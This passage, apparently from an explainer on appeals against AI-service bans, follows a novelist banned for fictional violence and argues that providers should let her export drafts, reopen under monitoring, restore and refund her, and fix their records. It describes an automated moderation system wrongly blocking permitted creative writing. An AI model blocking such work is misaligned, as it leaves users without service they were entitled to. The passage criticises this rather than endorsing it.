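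She also has to work while she waits. Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average to decide a case, and two months without her drafts could make her miss a deadline. The provider should let her export them on the first day. If the reviewer has real doubts about the ban, the provider could also reopen the account with closer monitoring until the appeal is over. Similarly, when OpenAI restricts sharing of a custom GPT, its creator may still be able to use it privately during an appeal.

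If she wins, the provider should restore everything, including any connected accounts it closed, and refund her for the time she lost. It should also correct its records and note that a reviewer confirmed the violence was fictional, so that it doesn't ban her again as a repeat offender when she writes her next chapter.
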